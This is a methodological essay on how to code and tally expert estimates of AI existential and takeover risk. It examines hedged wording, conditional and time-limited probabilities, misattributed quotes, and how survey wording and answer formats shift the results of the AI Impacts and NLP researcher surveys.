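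Readers of climate reports also tend to interpret likelihood terms as closer to 50% than intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found this bias when they asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give the probability they thought each one conveyed. The answers also varied with the readers' own views on climate change. Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues (2014) found the same bias when they repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*. Readers came closer to the official meaning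 when each sentence included the numerical range beside the words.

Most experts' estimates of existential catastrophe are well below 50%, so a coder with the same tendency as the readers in these studies would interpret them as higher than the experts intended. But the studies measured what readers understood, and a tally of expert opinion depends on what the speaker meant. The only good evidence of that is a number the same speaker gave for the same claim.

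In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), and a footnote put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The footnote makes clear what the phrase meant in that post, but other writers may use it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, used "meaningful risk" for Christiano's view two months later, when Christiano was describing a one-year risk closer to 10% than 1%.

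Experts also hedge numerical estimates. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, accepting an interviewer's range of more than 10% and less than 90%. It also quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. A coder should record both ranges as given. Taking the midpoint of Leike's range would attribute to him a 50% estimate of disaster, when he was reluctant to be precise.

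### Conditions and dates

The November figure comes from an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), in which Patel asked about the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within the next 6–12 months. Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said the risk would be significantly more than 10% if AI developers moved at full speed, without precautions that would significantly slow them down.

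Constantin (2026) rounded this remark in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The rounding is reasonable, but the remark fits a wider range of estimates than it might seem to. By subtraction, anything above 5.5% is closer to 10% than to 1%. By ratio, which is how people often compare small risks, the dividing line is √(1 × 10), or about 3.2%, and the 4% from September was already above it. Christiano did sound more alarmed in November, but a coder can't tell from this remark how far the estimate had moved.

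The higher figure, for a full-speed race, answers a different question. An overall probability combines what happens with and without the condition:

P(takeover) = P(full speed) × P(takeover, given full speed) + P(slower) × P(takeover, given slower)

Suppose someone thinks a full-speed race has a 40% chance of happening and would bring a 20% risk of takeover, while a slower path would bring a 3% risk. Their overall estimate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 3%, or 9.8%. Recording only the 20% figure, which is conditional on a race, would roughly double their estimate. The gap can be bigger, as Mowshowitz summarized Christiano's message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

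When a speaker gives only a conditional probability, the coder should leave the overall probability blank. Legg's range, for instance, applied to the first year after AI reached something like human level, and the quoted answer doesn't cover whether or when AI would reach that level. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives another reason to record conditions. A person's P(doom) may be high because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe or because they think it could but won't, and a single number doesn't distinguish between these views.

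The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Christiano put the chance of losing control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. If the risk stayed at 4% a year, the three-year chance would be 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%, so the 15% estimate implies that the yearly risk rises to about 6% in the second and third years. A constant 4% a year would give 34% over ten years. Coders should not publish that figure, because Christiano never gave it and the danger might be concentrated in a few years. But it shows why it would be misleading to list Christiano's 4% for one year next to another expert's 10% for a decade and conclude that the other expert was more worried.

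### How loss of control became extinction

The day after Christiano's September post, the news site Semafor covered it in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), which presented Christiano as one of the pioneers.

| Element | Christiano's post | The headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | "Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | Human extinction |
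| Probability | "Meaningful risk"; 4% in one year, 15% in three | None |
| Cause | A rapid acceleration in AI capabilities | None |
| Date | "The very near term" | None |
| Whose claim | Christiano's own | An Anthropic researcher's, which the pioneers "reaffirm" |

The article's summary quotes Christiano's words about loss of control accurately, so anyone who reads past the headline can see the difference, but a coder working from headlines would miss it.

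Christiano's post connects loss of control with mass death, but with several hedges. Christiano expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without better methods of alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and writes that if this happens, "most people could die". The claim contains two conditions, a verbal probability ("I expect"), a possibility word ("could") and a limit on the outcome ("most people", not everyone), and it gives no probability of extinction.

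Older figures suggest that the substitution matters. In 2023 estimates quoted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Christiano gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in the same period. If the same ratio applied to the 15% in the 2026 post, the chance of most people dying would be about 6.5%, although the 46% may have covered more than loss of control. The 15% belongs in a tally of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent loss of control, but a tally of extinction should leave Christiano's cell empty.

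### Whose estimate is it?

News reports disagree about who gave the warning in the Semafor headline. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, named Evan Hubinger, who was speaking after a colleague had resigned. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) also distinguished the speaker from the colleague. But a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), credited the figure to Jacob Coxon, the colleague who resigned and who alleges that AI insiders soften their wording in public. The first two reports make Hubinger the more likely source. A tally compiled from all three could easily count the same estimate twice, once for each researcher.

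Maxwell's summary also mentions that Hubinger considered current risks low and attached a condition, "without proper safeguards". The headline left out both. The CBS News wording has a smaller ambiguity, since a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone might mean a 10% chance that it becomes able to. Kent warned analysts against combining possibility words for this sort of reason. Most people would read the phrase as a 10% chance that AI does kill everyone, and a coder can record it that way if the original wording stays beside the number.

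Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, was then asked about the same figure on the BBC in September 2026. According to 凤凰网科技, he replied that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that 1% would be silly and that nobody really knew how to work it out. A coder should record this as agreement with someone else's estimate. A list showing Hubinger, Coxon and Hinton all at 10% may contain only one independent estimate.

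### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton gave two very different figures for the risk in an April 2024 question-and-answer session. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the higher one: "I actually think the risk is more than 50%, of the existential threat." Hinton went on to explain that this wasn't the usual public figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and he said an estimate that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10 to 20%.

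Consider a hypothetical tally of ten experts in which the nine other than Hinton give 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 25%. The figure chosen for Hinton changes some results but not others.

| Result for all ten | Hinton at "more than 50%" | Hinton at 10–20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | More than 12.4% | 8.4–9.4% |
| Median | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Share giving more than 50% | 10% | 0% |

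Counts from real lists can also depend on which of an expert's estimates is quoted. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Hinton's "more than 50 percent" but omits his lower, adjusted estimate. Nine of the people it quotes give a number or a range, and three of them clearly go above 50%. Using Hinton's adjusted estimate would reduce that count to two.

There is a good argument for using the adjusted figure. Informed colleagues' disagreement is evidence, and an expert who has taken it into account may have a better estimate than one who hasn't. A government with only one adviser would probably want the adjusted figure. But a tally already includes the colleagues, so if Hinton moves towards their views and the researcher then averages his estimate with theirs, their views count twice.

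If every expert defers to the group, the field seems to agree much more than it does. Suppose the group's average is 10% and everyone reports a figure three quarters of the way from their own view to that average. An expert who privately believes 60% then reports 22.5%. The average stays at 10%, but the range of reported opinion shrinks to a quarter of its real width. Personal figures are therefore better for measuring the spread of opinion, but few speakers say whether their figure is personal or adjusted for other people's views. Christiano called the September figures "all-things-considered", which suggests that they were already adjusted.

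Hinton's 10–20% has also covered different claims at different times. Bensinger and colleagues quote him suggesting that one might tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gives 10–20% as the chance of AI taking over and calls it "a wild guess". 凤凰网科技 reported that by September 2026 Hinton thought the danger might arrive in ten years or less, having once thought 30 to 50. If the percentage stays the same while the period gets shorter, the speaker has become more worried, but a tally of percentages alone won't show the change.

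### Is someone who says 5% worried?

A coder may have a clear number and still not know whether to call the person who gave it worried or skeptical. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues put the risk at 5%, so how a coder labels that one answer can change how a summary describes the whole field.

One way to choose a label is by expected harm, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of everyone dying equals 400 million expected deaths. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even this probability is "an obvious cause for extreme alarm". Hinton made a similar point in October 2026, saying that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (reported by Constantin, 2026, in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

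The alternative is to classify a statement by what the person thinks will happen. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe thinks it 19 times more likely that there will be no catastrophe than that there will be one. In Kent's table, 5% falls under "almost certainly not". A reader commenting on an article by AI Impacts wrote that an argument citing a 5% risk "clearly isn't trying to argue that it's likely". The reader thought the difference between a credible but unlikely threat and a near certainty was hugely important for how people act, since the first calls for hard work and the second might call for drastic measures.

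Classifying people by expected harm or by what they think will happen gives strange results if a coder applies either rule strictly. The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put existential catastrophe at 0.12%. If that meant everyone dying, it would still be 9.6 million expected deaths, and almost nobody would count as unworried under the first rule. Expected harm is also a better measure of how worried a person should be than of how worried they are. Under the second rule, Hinton's 10–20% makes Hinton a skeptic, which is absurd for someone who has spent years warning about the danger. Kent saw no conflict between calling an event "almost certain" not to happen and giving it "an appreciable chance, say five percent or less".

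If an expert gives a probability of 5%, the coder should record 5% and leave the label to whoever publishes the count. If five experts give 0.1, 3, 5, 15 and 60%, a reader can see that four are at 1% or more, three at 5% or more, two at 10% or more and one above 50%. Nobody could recover those counts if the coder had written "worried" or "skeptical" instead of the numbers.

Some critics object to the numbers themselves. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that it pointed to a serious risk and wasn't a specific prediction, and Christiano says in a footnote that he has no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. This is a reason to doubt that the figures forecast the future well, but they can still be accurate reports of what these people believe, which is what a tally of opinion measures.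 The coder can note beside each figure how confident the speaker is in it.

### What hedge-detection software can find

A researcher with thousands of statements may want a program to find the hedges. Usually, people mark the uncertain words in a set of sentences, and often the part of the sentence each word affects, and a program learns to do the same in new text. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) compared many such programs. On a scale where 100 means no missed or false detections, the best one scored about 86 at finding uncertain sentences in biology papers and about 60 on Wikipedia articles, where the wording is more varied. Newer language models can also pick out conditions, dates and outcomes, so they are useful for preparing statements for a human coder.

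These programs find uncertain wording but can't measure the strength of a belief. The AI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said "I think AI doom is 70% likely". A program trained on hedges could flag both "I think" and "likely", yet the sentence expresses some of the strongest alarm in the collection by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. A researcher who took more hedges to mean less concern would rank Kokotajlo as less concerned than someone who said "The risk is 1%."

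## Probability questions: how wording and answer format change the result

Asking experts for a number avoids having to interpret "unlikely" or "meaningful risk". But the number they give depends on how the question describes the outcome, what they have to assume and what form the answer takes. The AI Impacts surveys are especially good evidence of this, because the team asked randomly chosen groups of AI researchers different versions of the same question.

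### The surveys and their four questions

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, mostly with the same questions. In 2022, Grace and colleagues wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They got 738 responses, a 17% response rate. In 2023 they added four venues and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six in 2022. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 15% of the people they reached took part (2,778). The team offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work, and the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. The 2022 and 2023 results appeared together in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

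The team ran the survey again in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. They don't appear to have come out since, so the 2023 answers are still the latest published in the series and predate three years of rapid progress in AI.

Almost all participants in 2023 answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, they each answered one of three direct questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction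 or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period.

| Question in 2023 | Distinguishing words | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run impact | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Direct, general | "future AI advances causing" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
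| Direct, loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Direct, with a time limit | "future AI advances causing ... within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The loss-of-control version produced higher answers than the general one, with a median twice as high and a mean 3.2 points higher. Its answers should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the means less than once in a hundred surveys of this size, and Grace and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 2022 (20.5% and 15.7%). Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. The time limit lowered the mean slightly and left the median unchanged, as one would expect.

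The long-run question had the lowest mean of the four, even though largely the same people answered them all and two of its features should have raised the answers. "Extremely bad" covers some outcomes short of extinction or disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that very powerful AI will exist. The answer format is a likely reason for the low mean. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to "extremely bad" meant giving less to another outcome. On the direct questions, they typed a single number and didn't have to think about what else might happen.

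Grace and colleagues call the answers to the direct questions "mostly consistent", with medians of 5% or 10%. That is fair for the medians, but the means range from 9% to 19.4% across the four questions, so anyone who quotes a mean should say which question it came from.

The team had to code even some typed numbers. When someone entered "<20" for a numerical question, the team recorded 20, although the respondent had ruled that value out. This probably affected very few answers, but coders make the same kind of decision about a hedged quotation.

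### One set of answers, several headlines

The answers to the long-run question could support any of these headlines.

| Summary of the answers | Result | A headline it would support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 5% | Typical AI researcher sees a 1-in-20 chance of an extremely bad outcome |
| Mean | 9% | AI researchers put the chance at 9% on average |
| Share giving at least 5% | 58% | Most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance |
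| Share giving at least 10% | 38% | Most AI researchers put the chance below 10% |
| Share giving at least 25% | About 10% | One AI researcher in ten sees at least a 25% chance |
| Share giving any chance at all | At least 64% | Most AI researchers don't rule it out |

The last figure is a minimum because Grace and colleagues reported the share of respondents who gave some probability to both extremes, which leaves out anyone who gave probability only to the bad one.

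The mean is well above the median because a few people give very high answers, while nobody can answer below 0%. Ten invented answers reproduce the mean and median for the general direct question: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 38 and 80%. The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%, and the two highest answers account for 118 of the 162 points. If the 80% answer were 40% instead, the mean would fall to 12.2% and the median wouldn't change. If the four lowest answers were all 0%, the mean would fall only to 15.8%.

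The real answers were spread out in a similar way. The middle half spanned 19 percentage points. Since the median was 5%, the bottom of that range must lie between 0% and 5%, and the top between 19% and 24%. So about a quarter of the researchers gave roughly 20% or more, which the median alone doesn't show.

The median is a better measure of what a typical researcher thinks. The mean is more useful for combining everyone's estimates into one because it depends on how high the high answers are, but this also gives a few people who answer 80% or 90% a lot of influence.

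The choice of figure can also decide whether concern seems to have fallen, stayed the same or risen between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On the long-run question, the mean fell by about a third, from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016. On the general direct question, the mean rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

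The 5% median does not hold across all surveys either. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others that asked researchers from NeurIPS and ICML about the same five outcomes. The researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

### Optimists who see a 5% chance of disaster

Most of the researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance were optimists overall. On the long-run question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. That works out to about 33% of all respondents, more than half of the headline 58% who gave at least 5%. A two-camp scheme could class these optimists as either worried or unworried. Among pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good ones.

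The format made this pattern visible because it asked people to spread their probability over the whole range. Someone unsure about the long-run effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet has good reason to give every outcome some probability, since 0% means certainty that it won't happen. The pattern may also have a reason specific to AI, which is that enormous benefits and enormous harm are both more plausible results of a machine that can do everything better than people than things staying much as they are.

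Asking about extremely good outcomes as well as extremely bad ones also revealed a change that a question about disaster alone would have missed. Researchers' median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while their median for an extremely bad outcome remained at 5%.

### Do the questions exaggerate the risk?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from three researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond to the invitation.

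Dietterich objected that some questions told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. The long-run answers are conditional, like Christiano's estimate for a full-speed race, so quoting them as overall probabilities would be misleading. But the assumption can't explain the survey's main result, because the three direct questions didn't include it and their medians were at least as high.

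Dietterich also thought that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk and focused on how much to worry. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Her reply answers the charge that the survey was only about doom, but it doesn't show that the emphasis had no effect. Comparing the two halves' answers about extinction would be a more direct test.

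The survey's own results offer some support for Dietterich's view. The mean answer was 9% on the long-run question, which gives equal space to good and bad outcomes, and 16.2% on the general direct question, which mentions only catastrophe. The medians were the same, so a one-sided question seems to affect people who give high answers more than the typical researcher. O'Donovan and colleagues avoided suggesting a scenario by asking an open question, though theirs also asked only about worries.

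Van Erven complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The loss-of-control version does name a broad cause, and people who got it gave higher answers, so more detail wouldn't necessarily lower the numbers. But van Erven's concern about speculation still holds, because people with well-worked-out estimates shouldn't give one cause a higher probability than others give all causes combined.

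### Who stayed, who left and who never replied

Grace explains that far fewer than 2,778 people answered each extinction question because each respondent was given only one of three versions. About half got the general version, a quarter got the loss-of-control version and a quarter got the version with a time limit. Some critics took the low counts to mean that many people had skipped the questions, but 95% of respondents answered one of the three, and 97% answered the long-run question.

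Another worry is that people who found the questions absurd quit partway through. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace calculates how the median would change if the people who quit were exactly the least concerned. If the 5 least concerned people out of 100 left, the middle person of the original 100 would be about 45th from the bottom among the remaining 95, or roughly the 47th percentile. The answer at that percentile was still 5%, and it was still 5% when Grace allowed for another 5% skipping the question.

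The same reply is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. If the 27% who didn't finish had all been less concerned than those who did, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers, which could easily be below 5%. That assumption is extreme, but drop-out can't be dismissed for 2022 as it can for 2023.

People who never started the survey are a harder problem. Mitchell suspected that busy, senior researchers would ignore the invitation, while junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard" would reply. Grace and colleagues checked this using public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who hadn't responded. Mitchell was right about seniority, as researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as invitees in general. But among those who did take part, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, almost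 the same as the 58% for all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among those with at least 20 years in their field.

Mitchell also objected that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics. The comparison with non-respondents can't test this objection, because researchers who published at those conferences could be invited only if they had also published at one of the six venues.

Grace contains better evidence against the suspicion that people already alarmed about AI produced the 5% median. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median on the direct questions was also 5% among those who had thought about these impacts only a little or very little, who were the least likely to have a cause to promote.

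This doesn't rule out selection among people with little interest in the subject. Dietterich, for example, looked at the questions and left. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. If all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%. The real effect must be much smaller, because people could see only three pages without answering, and only the third mentioned extinction.

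About 15,000 others never opened the survey. For the 58% to fall below half among everyone invited, the share among non-respondents would have to be under about 49%:

(0.15 × 58%) + (0.85 × 49%) ≈ 50%

The claim that "most AI researchers give at least 5%" is fragile, even after all of Grace's checks, because a nine-point difference between respondents and non-respondents would not be unusual in a survey with a 15% response rate. "A large share of AI researchers give at least 5%" is much safer, because even if only 30% of non-respondents would have given at least 5%, the overall figure would be about 34%.

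Grace also asked people who declined the 2024 survey for their reasons. Only 12 out of tens of thousands replied. Two said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of existing problems. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common such reasons are, but they confirm that some researchers declined because of their views.

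### Guesses and forecasts

Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace largely agrees and says people should treat the answers as rough estimates. The case for collecting them anyway is that they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that governments have to act on somebody's guesses about the future.

The survey's own results are evidence that the guesses are unstable. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. These should be nearly the same event, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

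Answer format also had a large effect. When asked about machines outperforming people at every task, half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first group and 34 years in the second.

A tally of expert opinion can be sound even if the forecasts are inaccurate, but only if the experts have an opinion that the question can bring out. If two reasonable formats give answers 17 years apart, many respondents were probably forming a view as they answered, and the format helped shape it. Grace and colleagues recognize this problem, so they vary the wording and report the results for each version.

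### Asking for odds instead of percentages

The most extreme effect of answer format appears in a survey of 912 college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament. The respondents were largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who co-wrote a post about the tournament with the institute. When they gave percentages, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%.

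In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people example probabilities, such as the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and the chance that a random newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

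Both formats give people reference points. On a percentage scale, the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% without considering anything smaller. Odds don't have this lower limit, and the examples showed how small a probability can be. Anyone who thought extinction by AI was less likely than being killed by lightning had to write a number above 300,000. Whole percentages may have pushed answers too high, and the examples may have pushed them too low, so the experiment doesn't show which median is closer to what people believed.

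It also changed the examples and the answer format at the same time. Separating their effects would take four groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples. If the examples alone caused most of the difference, surveys could keep using percentages and add a few reference points.

These respondents were members of the public, and AI researchers may be harder to influence. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had views already and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still lower an expert's answer by a factor of 600.

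Grace doubts that researchers who answer 5% mean a tiny probability. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they meant what they said while those who answered 5% were confused and meant a minuscule chance. Grace also knows of only one study that has found the effect.

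The argument about whole numbers is strong for people who already had a probability in mind. It is weaker for those who had never thought of one, because they had nothing to round and may have used the scale to decide what counts as a small risk. Grace points out that researchers who had thought more about the subject didn't give lower answers. Their median on the direct questions was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. But like Field's respondents, they may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried, so this comparison can't show how further thought would change other people's answers.

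### Where to put the cutoff

These format effects matter most when a researcher turns probabilities into labels. Suppose a coder calls anyone who gives at least a 1% chance of extinction "worried". The median answer from graduates in the institute's survey would count as worried when given as a percentage, but the median answer given as odds was 300,000 times smaller than the cutoff. Researchers shouldn't apply a cutoff chosen for one format to answers in another without evidence that the two give similar results.

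Round numbers create a smaller problem. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, but the median was 5%, so no more than half can have given more than 5%. At least 8% must have answered exactly 5%. It is therefore accurate to say that most researchers in this sample gave at least 5%, but not that most gave more than 5%.

Grace and colleagues make the same kind of mistake when they describe the 51% of respondents on the loss-of-control question as giving "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another. Only "at least" fits a median of 10%, since no more than half of the answers can be above the median. A cutoff between popular answers, such as 7%, would avoid the problem.

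Preset answer ranges fix the cutoffs before anyone replies. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put a version of the general direct question to people attending a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and had them choose from seven ranges instead of typing a number. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people was in the 40–60% range. Most of the gap between that and the researchers' 5% probably reflects who chose to attend, but the added assumption may have contributed, and the study can't separate the two effects.

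The answer ranges would distort a comparison even if the audiences had been identical. The lowest range, "Under 5%", groups someone whose estimate is 4% with someone whose estimate is 1 in 30 million. The next was 5–20%, and Kestin and Soares counted everyone in it as 12.5% when calculating averages. Researchers who all typed 5% in the AI Impacts survey would, with the same views, have a mean of 12.5% in this one.

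## Agree-or-disagree and open-ended questions

Some surveys ask researchers whether they agree with a statement, or have them describe their worries in their own words, rather than asking for a number. In response to such questions, 36% of language researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their top worry. Both figures are widely quoted, the 36% as evidence that many experts fear AI and the 3% as evidence that hardly any do.

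### The statement about catastrophe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey. The survey covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which is the branch of AI that deals with human language. It ran in May and June 2022, and 480 people completed it. The published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

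The statement about catastrophe had five parts, each of which left something open.

| Words in the statement | What they leave open |
| --- | --- |
| "It is plausible that" | Whether the event is barely possible or fairly likely |
| "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" | Whether the system acts alone or people act on its advice |
| "could cause a catastrophe" | What kind of catastrophe, and how AI would cause it |
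| "this century" | Whether it might happen in 5 years or in 75 |
| "that is at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" | Whether humanity survives and recovers |

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The team deliberately left out a neutral answer and told people to choose one of the "weakly" answers if they leaned even slightly to one side. Anyone who couldn't take a side could answer that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough, or that they preferred not to say.

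The 36% combines "agree" and "weakly agree", so it may include people who were almost undecided. On some statements, such people were probably a large share of those counted as agreeing. For example, 30% agreed to some degree that NLP funding and jobs would collapse within ten years, but only 7% chose plain "agree". In the version of the paper published a year later, Michael and colleagues (2023) warn that their combined figures probably include many people who don't hold the opinion strongly.

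The 36% also excludes respondents who didn't take a side. They made up less than 20% of respondents for each statement, so between 29% and 36% of all respondents agreed, or at most 118 people.

Leaving out the undecided can change the results more when a survey offers a neutral answer. In the University College London (UCL) survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose "neither". Dropping the "neither" answers would raise agreement to 68%.

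### What people had in mind when they agreed

The catastrophe statement drew a lot of criticism in the survey's comment boxes. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. They are probably right, but "negative effects" covers much more than the statement did. The 36% figure is probably too high as an estimate of how many researchers expect a catastrophe, because respondents could agree with the statement without expecting one.

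Other respondents objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, since people choose the training data, the design and the use of every system. Someone who feels strongly about this could disagree with the statement and still think AI is very dangerous.

Respondents also imagined different events. According to Michael and colleagues, some called the idea of AI starting a nuclear war ridiculous because nobody would hand it the "big red button". The statement mentions nuclear war only to show how bad the catastrophe would be, so these respondents were answering a narrower question. Others thought that a mistake by an AI system with even a minor role in providing information could be disastrous if international tensions were high enough. A person can worry about such a mistake without believing that AI will escape human control.

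The team also used a statistical method to find opinions that tended to occur together. In one group, agreement with the catastrophe statement went with thinking that most NLP research is scientifically dubious, that much research on explaining AI models is on the wrong track, and that the field's future impact won't be good. This pattern explained only about 5% of the variation in the data, so it describes few individuals well. Agreement with the catastrophe statement also tended to go with treating AGI as an important concern. The "worried" 36% may therefore include both people who expect AI to become extremely powerful and people who think it is unreliable.

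The hardest word to interpret is "plausible", which the team acknowledges can mean anything from "possible" to "likely". Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war at 5%. If 36 take "plausible" to mean "possible" and 64 take it to mean "likely", 36% will agree and 64% will disagree, despite holding the same belief. As with any other possibility word, a coder should record agreement as "possible" and leave the probability blank. The severity should be coded as "very large", since such a catastrophe need not be existential.

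Most of the people who agreed were optimistic about their own field. Overall, 87% of those who took a side expected NLP research to have a good net impact in the future. Among these optimists, 32% also called a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of the pessimists. But there were so many more optimists that they still made up most of the people who agreed:

(0.87 × 32%) ÷ (0.87 × 32% + 0.13 × 60%) ≈ 78%

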